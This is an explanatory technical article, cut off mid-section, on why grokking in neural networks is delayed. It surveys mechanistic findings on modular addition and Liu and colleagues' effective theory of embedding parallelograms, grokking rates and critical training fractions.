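# Why grokking is delayed: representation-learning and weight-norm theories

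## What grokking is and what a theory of it must explain

Grokking is when a neural network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's answers on a set of training examples closer to the correct ones. Researchers then evaluate the network on test examples that they kept out of training. A network that does well on the training examples but badly on the test examples has overfitted, and researchers usually don't expect more training to help. In a grokking run, however, the network answers every training example correctly, does badly on the test examples for thousands more steps, and then starts to answer them correctly too, sometimes all of them.

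### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of binary operations. Each example is an equation a ∘ b = c, where ∘ might stand for addition, division or the composition of two permutations. The network trains on some of the equations and has to supply the answers to the rest.

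Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy reached nearly 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the withheld half improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on the withheld equations, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone watching it would have had good reason to stop the run.

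The delay in grokking is the number of training steps between the memorisation time, when training accuracy passes a stated threshold (say 99%), and the grokking time, when test accuracy passes the same threshold. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) similarly define grokking as a non-trivial gap between two points in training. They say it is unclear whether test accuracy must also rise suddenly, and they accept gradual rises. Defining grokking by the delay alone seems safer, because how sudden the rise is depends partly on what one measures.

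The delay also depends steeply on the training fraction, the share of all possible examples used for training. Power and colleagues measured this on the permutations of five objects. At training fractions around 25–30%, removing 1% of the data raised the median grokking time by 40–50%, so five such cuts would multiply it by roughly five to eight. Memorisation time stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Scarce data therefore lengthens the gap between memorisation and generalisation rather than slowing all of training. Below some critical fraction the network does not generalise at all, and with plentiful data training and validation accuracy rise together.

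### Modular addition, and the parts of a network

Most of the theory concerns one task, addition modulo a prime number p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as a clock does with hours. For p = 5, the whole task fits in a table of 25 cells. The 18 filled cells are training examples and the question marks are test examples, so the training fraction is 72%.

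| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **a = 1** | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **a = 2** | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **a = 3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

A person fills the gaps at once because they already know what the numerals mean. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no order, so it can learn about "3" only from the equations in which that symbol occurs.

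The network first turns each symbol into an embedding, a vector of numbers that training can adjust. The rest of the network, called the decoder, turns the embeddings of a and b into an answer. In the simplest model of the task, from *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), the network adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to the decoder, so its output is $\mathrm{Dec}(E_a + E_b)$. For classification, the output is a list of scores, or logits, one for each possible answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score.

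Initialisation is the random choice of starting weights for training. The weight norm, $\|\theta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean length of the vector $\theta$ of all weights, and it measures how large the weights are overall. Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero during training. In Power and colleagues' experiments, it more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

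### Two forms of weight decay

Two different procedures go by the name of weight decay, and formulas for the grokking time hold for one and fail for the other. The older recipe adds a penalty to the loss $L$, which becomes $L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. The gradient of this L2 penalty is $\lambda\theta$. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the steps), the update is

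$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

so every weight loses the same small proportion of itself at each step. Here the penalty and the decay are the same thing.

They come apart with Adam, the optimiser in most grokking experiments. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the pull towards zero as well, and weights with large gradients decay less. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces true decay under an adaptive optimiser of this kind. Even momentum, which averages recent gradients without rescaling them, is enough to break the equivalence, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025). Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy, AdamW, applies the decay outside the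 rescaling:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t,$$

where $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient of $L$ and of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the notation of recent textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The original paper wrote the loss per step as $\lambda$, without the factor $\eta$. The difference matters when one reads off settings: grokking papers often use $\lambda = 1$, which in the original notation would wipe out the weights at every step.

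Once the network has fitted its training data, the gradient of $L$ is close to zero. Under AdamW only the last term remains, and the weight norm shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, falling by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. That is 1,000 steps for the common settings $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the penalty is nearly the whole gradient by then, and Adam divides it by its own size, so each weight moves towards zero by about $\eta$ per step, almost regardless of $\lambda$. A theory that ties the delay to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ therefore applies to decoupled decay, as in AdamW, but not to Adam with an L2 penalty.

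### The solution that trained networks reach

Power and colleagues had already plotted the output weights of networks trained on modular addition and noticed that the numbers lay around a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such networks use this circle. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs, using AdamW with the settings above, and then reverse-engineered the trained network.

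The embedding places each number $n$ on a circle, at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency: it fixes how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. In coordinates, $n$ becomes the pair $\cos(w_k n), \sin(w_k n)$. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the middle of the network does this with the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

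and its counterpart for the sine, where $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$ are the two angles. The last layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The cosine is largest when its argument is a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when $c$ is the right answer. Reduction modulo 113 comes free, because a circle closes on itself.

One frequency is not enough in practice. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, but at $k = 35$ it scores −0.990. Summing a few frequencies leaves one clear peak at the correct answer. The main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Networks trained from other random seeds used three or four frequencies, and different ones. The evidence that the network computes this way is strong by the standards of the field. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance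 in the scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

The details vary with the architecture. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a wide two-layer network in which each hidden neuron settles on a single frequency, all frequencies occur, and the errors of individual neurons cancel in the sum. In a similar network, Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found input weights shaped like square waves rather than cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent need not find waves just because a network can add with them, and researchers are still working out why it does. He, Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for small initial weights. The frequencies within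 a neuron compete, and the one that happens to start out largest and best aligned between the two layers wins.

### Slow growth, sudden accuracy

Because they knew the final solution, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier points in the run, using two measures. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after deleting the five key frequencies from the network's output. The deletion should barely affect a network that works as a lookup table, so a rising excluded loss means that the network has come to depend on those frequencies. *Restricted loss* is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies.

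Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is a pass through the training data, here a single step), the network memorised the training data without using the frequencies of its final solution. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the network kept changing while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. Excluded loss rose throughout this period, and restricted loss and the sum of squared weights began to fall. Test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400, in a phase that the paper calls cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking in these terms.

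Accuracy can jump even when a network improves steadily, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose the correct answer's score rises from zero by one unit every 1,000 steps, and the strongest wrong answer, left over from memorisation, scores between 5.5 and 6.5 depending on the example. Accuracy stays at 0 for 5,500 steps, then climbs to 100% over the next 1,000, although the score rises at the same rate throughout. Nanda and colleagues' network behaved somewhat like this. When they removed the frequencies that its general solution didn't use from its output partway through training, its accuracy improved, so the means to generalise were already present while noise still hid them. This threshold effect is probably not the full explanation, because some of the underlying quantities also speed up. The slope of the restricted loss changes when grokking begins,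 and the weight norm falls faster from then on.

There is a catch in the method. One needs the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and a curve that one can draw only afterwards is no forecast. (The paper mentions a way round this, which is to compute excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and take the largest.)

How early the structure appears is also an open question. Swaroop took networks at the point where training accuracy first reached 99%, read off the dominant frequency and phases of each neuron, and rebuilt the weights as perfect waves. The rebuilt networks got a substantial share of the test examples right, while the originals got almost none. In his most striking case, with 30% of the training labels corrupted, the same procedure raised the test accuracy of fully trained networks from 0.40% to 95.8%. He concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present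 at memorisation. That may go too far, since the procedure takes only frequencies and phases from the network and supplies the wave shape itself. The work is also a single-author preprint on one small architecture. But it agrees with Nanda and colleagues on the main point, that the network keeps changing internally while test accuracy stays flat.

### What is left to explain

A lookup table and the Fourier solution fit the training data equally well, so the training loss alone does not explain why the network generalises. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay favours the Fourier solution because it fits the data with smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without some regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), and without it excluded loss did not rise either. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, could replace weight decay. However, Power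 and colleagues introduced grokking with a million-step run that used Adam with no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues guess that optimiser instabilities act as the regulariser in such runs.

Miller and colleagues sort the proposed explanations for the delay into three families. The first is that useful representations form slowly. The second, which goes back to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), is that the initial weights are too large. The third is that the network's features hardly change early in training. Slow growth of the Fourier solution fits the first family most directly, but the other two could still explain why the growth is slow.

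Finally, a theory must explain what determines when grokking happens. The timing depends on the training fraction, the strength of weight decay, and chance. Nanda and colleagues' five main runs differed only in their random seed, and all had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they grokked at different times. The researchers say they cannot predict when the transition will come, even though they had produced one of the most complete descriptions of a trained network up to that point.

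Physicists call a model an effective theory when it keeps a few large-scale variables of a complicated system, drops the rest, and still predicts how the system behaves. For example, one can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking its molecules. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues applied this idea to grokking. Their theory keeps only the positions of the embeddings. It leaves out the decoder and replaces the true training loss with a simpler one that depends only on those positions. No real network trains on that loss, so the theory's value depends on whether its predicted times match those of networks trained in the ordinary way.

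## The representation account: an effective theory of how embeddings organise

Liu and colleagues built their theory for addition without a modulus, where the structure that generalises is a straight line, which is easier to analyse than a circle. The network adds numbers from 0 to $p-1$, and $i+j$ and $j+i$ count as the same example, so there are $p(p+1)/2$ examples, or 55 for $p=10$. The network's output is again $\mathrm{Dec}(E_i+E_j)$. In the regression version, the target for each answer is a fixed random vector, so the targets don't encode the fact that 7 lies between 6 and 8. Any numerical order in the embeddings must therefore come from the examples.

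In a network that generalises fully, the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, $E_k = a + kb$. The theory describes how training moves them there from random positions and how long that takes.

The observation behind this account, that embeddings become structured when the network generalises, has held up well. In a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53, the embeddings showed no visible pattern while the network memorised and formed a circle when it generalised. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) measured how pronounced the clearest loop formed by the embeddings was for addition modulo 197. In a simple feed-forward network, this measure rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 at grokking. There is also some evidence from intervention that the link is causal, which correlation alone can't establish. In the network studied in *Tracing the Path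 to Grokking* (2025), freezing the embeddings at their random starting values kept them unstructured and suppressed grokking.

### Parallelograms

Four numbers $(i,j,m,n)$ form a parallelogram when

$$E_i+E_j=E_m+E_n,$$

up to a small numerical tolerance. The name comes from geometry: $E_i$ and $E_j$ are opposite corners, $E_m$ and $E_n$ are the other two, and the diagonals share a midpoint. With one-dimensional embeddings the figure is flat, but the equation is the same.

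Parallelograms matter because they let the network answer examples it was not trained on. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both, so a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also answers 14 for 5 + 9.

Two propositions connect parallelograms to training. According to Proposition 1, every parallelogram in a network with zero training loss is arithmetically correct, i.e. $i+j=m+n$. To prove it, suppose that $E_i+E_j=E_m+E_n$. The decoder then gives the same output for both pairs. With zero training loss, this output equals the targets for both $i+j$ and $m+n$. Different answers have different targets, so $i+j=m+n$. The proof implicitly requires both pairs to be in the training set, since zero training loss does not constrain the outputs for other pairs.

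Proposition 2 is the converse. Suppose the training set contains $(i,j)$ and $(m,n)$ with $i+j=m+n$, the training loss is zero, and the decoder is injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Then $(i,j,m,n)$ is a parallelogram. This follows because both pairs have the same target, so $\mathrm{Dec}(E_i+E_j)=\mathrm{Dec}(E_m+E_n)$, and injectivity gives $E_i+E_j=E_m+E_n$.

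Injectivity is a strong assumption. A decoder could instead learn to map several separate regions of its input space to "14", and so fit the data without any parallelogram.

Parallelograms also combine into new ones. For $p=6$, the training pairs 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 give $E_0+E_4=E_1+E_3$, and the pairs 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 give $E_1+E_5=E_2+E_4$. Adding the two equations and cancelling leaves $E_0+E_5=E_2+E_3$, so the network can now infer 2 + 3 from 0 + 5. Liu and colleagues then add 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3, and the equations together force all six embeddings onto a line. That takes seven of the 21 possible examples (they count eight, but list 2 + 4 twice).

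### From structure to accuracy

The representation quality index, or RQI, is the share of all arithmetically correct parallelograms that the embeddings actually contain:

$$\mathrm{RQI}=\frac{\text{parallelograms present in the embeddings}}{\text{all parallelograms with } i+j=m+n}.$$

A perfect line scores 1, and random embeddings almost always score 0.

Liu and colleagues also predict a network's accuracy from its embeddings. They count the training examples and every withheld example that forms a parallelogram with a training example, then divide by the total number of examples. For $p=10$ and one-dimensional embeddings, this predicted accuracy matched the real accuracy well across training fractions, which is good evidence that these networks generalise through parallelograms. However, the calculation uses the embeddings at the end of training, so it isn't a forecast.

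Even embeddings that form a perfect line don't guarantee perfect accuracy. The only pair that sums to 0 is 0 + 0, so if the training set leaves it out, the model can't learn the answer from any other example. For $p=10$, the same is true of 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9.

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, found a similar link between order and accuracy in networks with two-dimensional embeddings trained on addition modulo 17. Their embeddings settled into either circles or grids. He trained 100 networks at each of several strengths of weight decay and counted the imperfections in the embeddings that had not formed a circle. Networks with more imperfections were less accurate on withheld examples, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.92.

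### The effective loss

Let $P_0(D)$ be the set of parallelograms that the training data $D$ call for: all $(i,j,m,n)$ with $i+j=m+n$ and both pairs in $D$. Liu and colleagues replace the true training loss with

$$\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\ell_0}{Z_0},\qquad \ell_0=\frac{1}{|P_0(D)|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P_0(D)}\left|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\right|^2,\qquad Z_0=\sum_k |E_k|^2 .$$

Here the embeddings are normalised: one first subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. They then move downhill on $\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

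$$\frac{dE_i}{dt}=-\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{eff}}}{\partial E_i}.$$

Each term of $\ell_0$ works like a spring between two pair sums that have the same answer. The decoder and the targets have disappeared.

Liu and colleagues motivate the springs with a simplified network whose decoder is linear, $D(x)=Ax+b$. Take two pair sums with the same answer, and let $r$ be half the difference between them. Gradient flow on the ordinary squared error then gives

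$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta_x A^{\mathsf T}A\,r,$$

where $\eta_x$ is the learning rate of the embeddings. The two sums attract each other with a force proportional to their distance. If the decoder learns infinitely slowly, $A$ keeps its initial value, for which $A^{\mathsf T}A$ is roughly the identity matrix under standard initialisation, and the attraction becomes the spring in $\ell_0$. So the derivation holds for a linear decoder that hardly learns at all. A network that memorises quickly has a very different decoder, so it seems best to judge the effective loss by its predictions.

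The division by $Z_0$ doesn't come out of this derivation. Liu and colleagues add it to stop the embeddings from collapsing. On its own, $\ell_0$ has a useless minimum with every embedding at zero, and gradient descent would shrink the embeddings towards it. Dividing by $Z_0$ removes the incentive: doubling every embedding multiplies both $\ell_0$ and $Z_0$ by four and leaves the ratio unchanged. Since pure rescaling doesn't alter the loss, the gradient has no component in that direction, which means that $\sum_k E_k\cdot\partial\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}/\partial E_k=0$. It follows that

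$$\frac{dZ_0}{dt}=2\sum_k E_k\cdot\frac{dE_k}{dt}=0 .$$

The total squared length of the embeddings never changes, so embeddings that don't start at zero can't all end there.

The theory's other conserved quantity is the sum of the embeddings, $C=\sum_k E_k$. The published proof of its conservation omits a term. Including it gives $dC/dt=(2\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}/Z_0)\,C$, so the sum stays constant only if it starts at zero. The omission doesn't affect the theory, because normalised embeddings have mean zero.

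The effective loss has attraction but no repulsion. In a real network, the decoder must distinguish different answers, which pushes their pair sums apart and prevents collapse. Muşat simulated both forces with 17 particles, one for each number. Pair sums with the same answer attracted each other with a constant force, and those with different answers repelled each other more strongly the closer they were. With a third force, which aligned pair sums with the origin, the particles formed the same circles and grids as the embeddings of his trained networks.

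### The grokking rate

Because $\ell_0$ is quadratic, its gradient is linear and one can solve the motion exactly. For one-dimensional embeddings, write $R=(E_0,\dots,E_{p-1})$. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-HR,\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z_0}\frac{\partial^2\ell_0}{\partial E_i\,\partial E_j}.$$

The exact gradient has one more term, proportional to $R$, which keeps $Z_0$ constant. This term stretches the whole arrangement evenly, so it doesn't affect how fast errors shrink relative to the line.

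The matrix $H$ has $p$ eigenvectors $v_i$. Each is a pattern of displacements that keeps its shape and shrinks at its own rate, the eigenvalue $\kappa_i$:

$$R(t)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i\,e^{-\kappa_i t},$$

where the numbers $a_i$ depend on the starting positions. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting all the embeddings together, or stretching the line, breaks none of the equations. The third-smallest rate, $\kappa_3$, is the grokking rate. (Liu and colleagues write it as $\lambda_3$, but $\lambda$ usually stands for weight decay.)

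If $\kappa_3$ is positive, every departure from the line decays, and the slowest shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $1/(\kappa_3\eta)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the embeddings' learning rate. If $\kappa_3$ is zero, at least one departure never decays, so the training data don't force the embeddings onto a line.

### The case of four numbers

With $p=4$ there are ten possible examples and only three possible parallelograms. Liu and colleagues take a training set of six examples, 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, which calls for all three:

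$$E_0+E_2=2E_1,\qquad E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2,\qquad E_1+E_3=2E_2 .$$

They use this case to list the arrangements that a network might reach, but it is also small enough to work out the grokking rate by hand. Move everything in each equation to one side and write the coefficients of $E_0,\dots,E_3$ as a vector:

$$v_1=(1,-2,1,0),\qquad v_2=(1,-1,-1,1),\qquad v_3=(0,1,-2,1).$$

With $n$ equations in play, $\ell_0=\frac1n\sum (v\cdot R)^2$, and differentiating twice gives

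$$H=\frac{2}{nZ_0}\sum v v^{\mathsf T}.$$

The calculation is short because $v_2=v_1+v_3$. Consider the pattern $u=(1,-1,-1,1)$, which pushes 0 and 3 one way and 1 and 2 the other. Its products with the three vectors are $v_1\cdot u=2$, $v_2\cdot u=4$ and $v_3\cdot u=2$. So, with all three equations,

$$\sum v\,(v\cdot u)=2v_1+4v_2+2v_3=6u,$$

which makes $u$ an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. The pattern $(1,-3,3,-1)$ is another, with eigenvalue 10. The table gives the results for three sets of equations.

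| Equations from the training data | Eigenvalues of $\sum vv^{\mathsf T}$ | $\kappa_3$ | Line forced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0, 0, 6, 10 | $\frac{2}{3Z_0}\times 6=4/Z_0$ | yes |
| $E_0+E_2=2E_1$ and $E_1+E_3=2E_2$ | 0, 0, 2, 10 | $\frac{2}{2Z_0}\times 2=2/Z_0$ | yes |
| $E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2$ alone | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | no |

The equation $E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2$ is the sum of the other two, so it adds no new constraint on the embeddings. Yet removing it, by deleting the single training example 0 + 3, halves the grokking rate. If the embeddings have unit variance, then $Z_0=4$, and at a learning rate of 0.001 the time $1/(\kappa_3\eta)$ rises from 1,000 steps to 2,000. The theory therefore explains how extra data can speed up grokking even when the existing data already determine the solution, which counting independent equations would not show.

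Not every added example has this effect, because $\ell_0$ is an average and a new equation reduces the weight of the others. Adding $E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2$ to the other two equations speeds up the slow pattern but slows the fast one, from $10/Z_0$ to about $6.7/Z_0$. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that $\kappa_3$ rises with the amount of data on average.

The equation $E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2$ on its own allows positions such as 0, 1, 5 and 6, which are symmetric but not evenly spaced. Nothing then pulls $E_1$ to the midpoint between $E_0$ and $E_2$.

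Trained networks often learn less structure than their data allow. Although the six examples should produce a line, the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on them reached every possible arrangement, including ones with missing parallelograms. Their larger experiments with $p=10$ showed the same shortfall. So the equations set an upper limit on the structure, and a trained network may fall short of it.

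### The critical training fraction

For $p=10$, the one-dimensional embeddings are ten unknown numbers, and two degrees of freedom (shift and stretch) always remain. Forcing the embeddings into a line therefore takes eight independent equations. An answer with $k$ training examples contributes $k-1$ equations. A random 22 examples (40% of the table) give about 8.3 equations on average. Some of these will follow from the others, so a typical training set of this size has barely enough.

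Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set forces a line and found that it rises sharply around a training fraction of 0.4. They then trained networks and found that the median number of steps to reach an RQI of 0.95 also changed sharply near 0.4. This is the theory's best result because it explains why a critical fraction exists. Below that fraction, $\kappa_3$ is zero for most training sets, and training for longer doesn't help.

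The threshold of 0.4 is specific to $p=10$. The number of equations needed grows in proportion to $p$, while the number of possible examples grows in proportion to $p^2$, so this counting argument implies a lower threshold for larger $p$.

The experiment on a task where order matters used the permutation group $S_3$, the six ways of rearranging three objects. Their 36 ordered pairs are the examples. The embeddings are 3 × 3 matrices, which the network multiplies instead of adding, so a generalised parallelogram is $E_aE_b=E_cE_d$. Because matrices don't commute, deducing a new parallelogram takes three known ones, compared with two for addition. The transition came at a training fraction of about 0.5.

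This result is weaker than the one for addition. Liu and colleagues observed the threshold in training rather than deriving it from the theory beforehand, and they took it from the best of 11 random seeds, whereas for addition they used the median. Actual accuracy on $S_3$ was also at least as high as the accuracy predicted from parallelograms, so they conclude that the networks must also have generalised in some other way.

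Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found that the critical fraction depends on the optimiser as well as the data. He trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic with several optimisers, and the grokking time rose sharply at a different training fraction for each. Momentum in particular reduced both the grokking time and the amount of data needed. It therefore seems better to treat the count of equations as a minimum. The data must at least determine the structure, and how much more a network needs depends on how it is trained.

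Work by two of the original researchers supports the same conclusion. In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained networks to predict whether a relation holds between two of 30 items, such as whether two numbers leave the same remainder after division by 3. Specifying which of three classes each item belongs to takes about $30\log_2 3\approx 48$ bits. Each yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit, so a network needs at least 48 of the 900 examples. It needs more in practice because many examples repeat what others imply. Under a rough formula that allows for this repetition, about 108 examples, or 12% of the table, are enough to infer 90% of the answers. The networks' accuracy roughly followed the theoretical curve but needed somewhat more examples to rise. The gap narrowed when the network had a simpler decoder suited to the relation.

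### Predicted and measured times

The effective theory also predicts that grokking takes a number of steps proportional to $1/(\kappa_3\eta)$. Liu and colleagues tested this on addition with $p=10$ and an embedding learning rate of 0.001, taking the measured time as the step at which the RQI passed 0.95. Predicted and measured times both fell as the training fraction grew, but their values did not match.

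They also compared how the embeddings moved in the simulated flow and in a trained network. In both, ten scattered points formed an evenly spaced line after about $3/(\kappa_3\eta)$ steps. By then the slowest-decaying error has shrunk to about 5% of its initial size. The researchers describe this agreement too as qualitative, and suspect that the differences arise because the theory leaves out the decoder.

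A time measured using the RQI marks when the embeddings become ordered, which is not quite the grokking time in the usual sense. The two times should be close where parallelograms predict accuracy well, as they do in this small model, but one would have to check this in other settings.

### Many dimensions and circles

The close match between structure and accuracy holds for one-dimensional embeddings, but Liu and colleagues don't expect it to carry over to many dimensions. Suppose the embeddings have 256 coordinates, the first forms a perfect line, and the other 255 are random. No parallelogram holds exactly, so the RQI is close to 0, but a decoder that ignores the random coordinates could still generalise perfectly. A useful index would have to account for which coordinates the decoder uses, and Liu and colleagues leave that to future work.

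Their transformer for addition modulo 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings, behaved rather like this. When they kept only the few directions along which the final embeddings varied most, the network still reached 99% accuracy. Part of the circular structure was visible in the random initial embeddings, if one knew which directions to look along.

Modular addition poses a deeper problem for exact parallelograms. If every pair of equal sums modulo $p$ formed a parallelogram, $E_{k+1}-E_k$ would be the same vector for every $k$. Taking $p$ such steps returns to the starting embedding, so that vector would have to be zero and all the embeddings would be identical. A network can't add correctly with identical embeddings, so no network of the form $\mathrm{Dec}(E_a+E_b)$ can fit the full modular table with an injective decoder. Proposition 2 therefore doesn't apply to modular addition, the task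 most grokking research relies on.

When the embeddings in Muşat's networks formed a circle, pair sums with the same answer lay along a line through the origin, some on opposite sides of the origin, instead of meeting at a point. The decoder divided the plane into slices that met at the origin. Liu and colleagues had also seen such slices, and suggest measuring distance as the decoder does, so that two points in the same slice count as close. This would probably preserve the idea of a parallelogram, at least for sums in the same slice, but it would bring the decoder back into a theory that is simple because it leaves the decoder out.

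### Why the theory does not yield a delay

The length of the delay depends on both the memorisation time and the grokking time, but the effective theory estimates only the grokking time. The network's output, which determines training accuracy, doesn't appear in $\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Suppose the embeddings need 3,000 steps to form a line. If the decoder can fit the training examples from random embeddings in 300 steps, the delay is 2,700 steps. If the decoder needs 3,000 steps, training and test accuracy rise together and there is no grokking. The value of $\kappa_3$ can be the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues used experiments to find the conditions under which a delay appears, varying the learning rates and the weight decay and sorting the outcomes into four phases of learning.

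Proposition 2 implies that if the decoder is injective and the training loss is exactly zero, the embeddings already form the parallelograms that the data require. Such a network can't be on the grokking plateau, where the fit is perfect but the structure is missing. A network on the plateau must therefore have either a decoder that maps different pair sums to the same answer or a training loss that is small but not zero, and the theory's idealised model excludes both.

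It is also unclear what would keep the embeddings moving on the plateau. The spring-like forces from $\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}$ act on the embeddings until the parallelograms are complete, however well the network fits its data, but in a real network the force from the training loss fades once the network's answers are right.

Later theories put the decoder back in. Baek and colleagues let a linear decoder learn at the same time as the embeddings. Two embeddings that belong together may then meet, or the decoder may adapt first and the attraction die out before they do. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, took the opposite limit to the 2022 theory: instead of a decoder that hardly learns, he assumed one that adjusts instantly to the best fit for the current embeddings. For a two-layer network with squared error, many hidden units and very small weight decay $\lambda$, he derived a cost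 that depends on the embeddings alone:

$$\mathcal R(E)=\lambda\left(\|E\|^2+\|W^*(E)\|^2\right),$$

where $W^*(E)$ is the smallest set of decoder weights that fits the training data exactly. Structured embeddings lower this cost because a decoder with smaller weights can then do the job.

In this model the network has memorised its training data from step 0, so all the time the structure takes to form counts as delay. Musat simulated the flow for addition modulo 37 with 70% of the examples. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the embeddings formed circles. His model supplies two things the effective theory lacks, a memorised starting point and a force that acts after memorisation. But the force comes entirely from weight decay, so the result supports the weight-norm account as much as the representation account.

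Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, goes further and derives the order of events. In his two-layer network, the training signal that reaches the hidden layer is random noise at first, so the output layer fits the data using random features. The signal carries usable information about the answers only after this fit, and with small weight decay its strength is proportional to the weight decay. Each hidden neuron then climbs towards a peak of an energy function that depends on the training data. For modular addition with an odd modulus and a squared activation function, Tian proved that every peak is a wave of a single frequency, as in the Fourier solution, when the training data cover the full addition table. The peaks that generalise remain if there is enough training data, but with too little, the neurons settle on features that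 only memorise. In his experiments on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

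## Competition between embeddings and decoder, and the role of embedding scale

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues attribute the delay to a race between the decoder and the embeddings. A fast, flexible decoder can learn the right answer to every training example while the embeddings are still in random positions. The force that would have arranged the embeddings then fades. If the embeddings organise first, there is little or no delay. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the speed and strength of each part and recording when training and test accuracy rose.

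### Four phases of learning

They sorted their runs into four phases, with 90% accuracy as the threshold and 100,000 steps as the time limit.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
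| Confusion | no | no | – |

These limits are conventions, and a change of phase shows only that the delay crossed one of them, not how far it moved. The division run that made grokking famous would count as memorisation here, because its test accuracy had barely improved by step 100,000. A run that memorises at step 100 and generalises at step 1,000 counts as comprehension, although generalising took ten times as long.

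### Learning rates and decoder weight decay

Most of the sweeps used addition with $p=10$, one-dimensional embeddings and 45 of the 55 examples for training. This training fraction is about twice the critical one, so scarce data probably did not cause the failures to generalise. The test set had only ten examples, so a network had to get at least nine right to reach 90% accuracy.

In the first sweep, the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder each ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. Networks with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorised. Those with a very slow decoder and fast embeddings generalised late because the decoder learned slowly. This need not be grokking, since a slow decoder also fits the training data late. Comprehension required embeddings that learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

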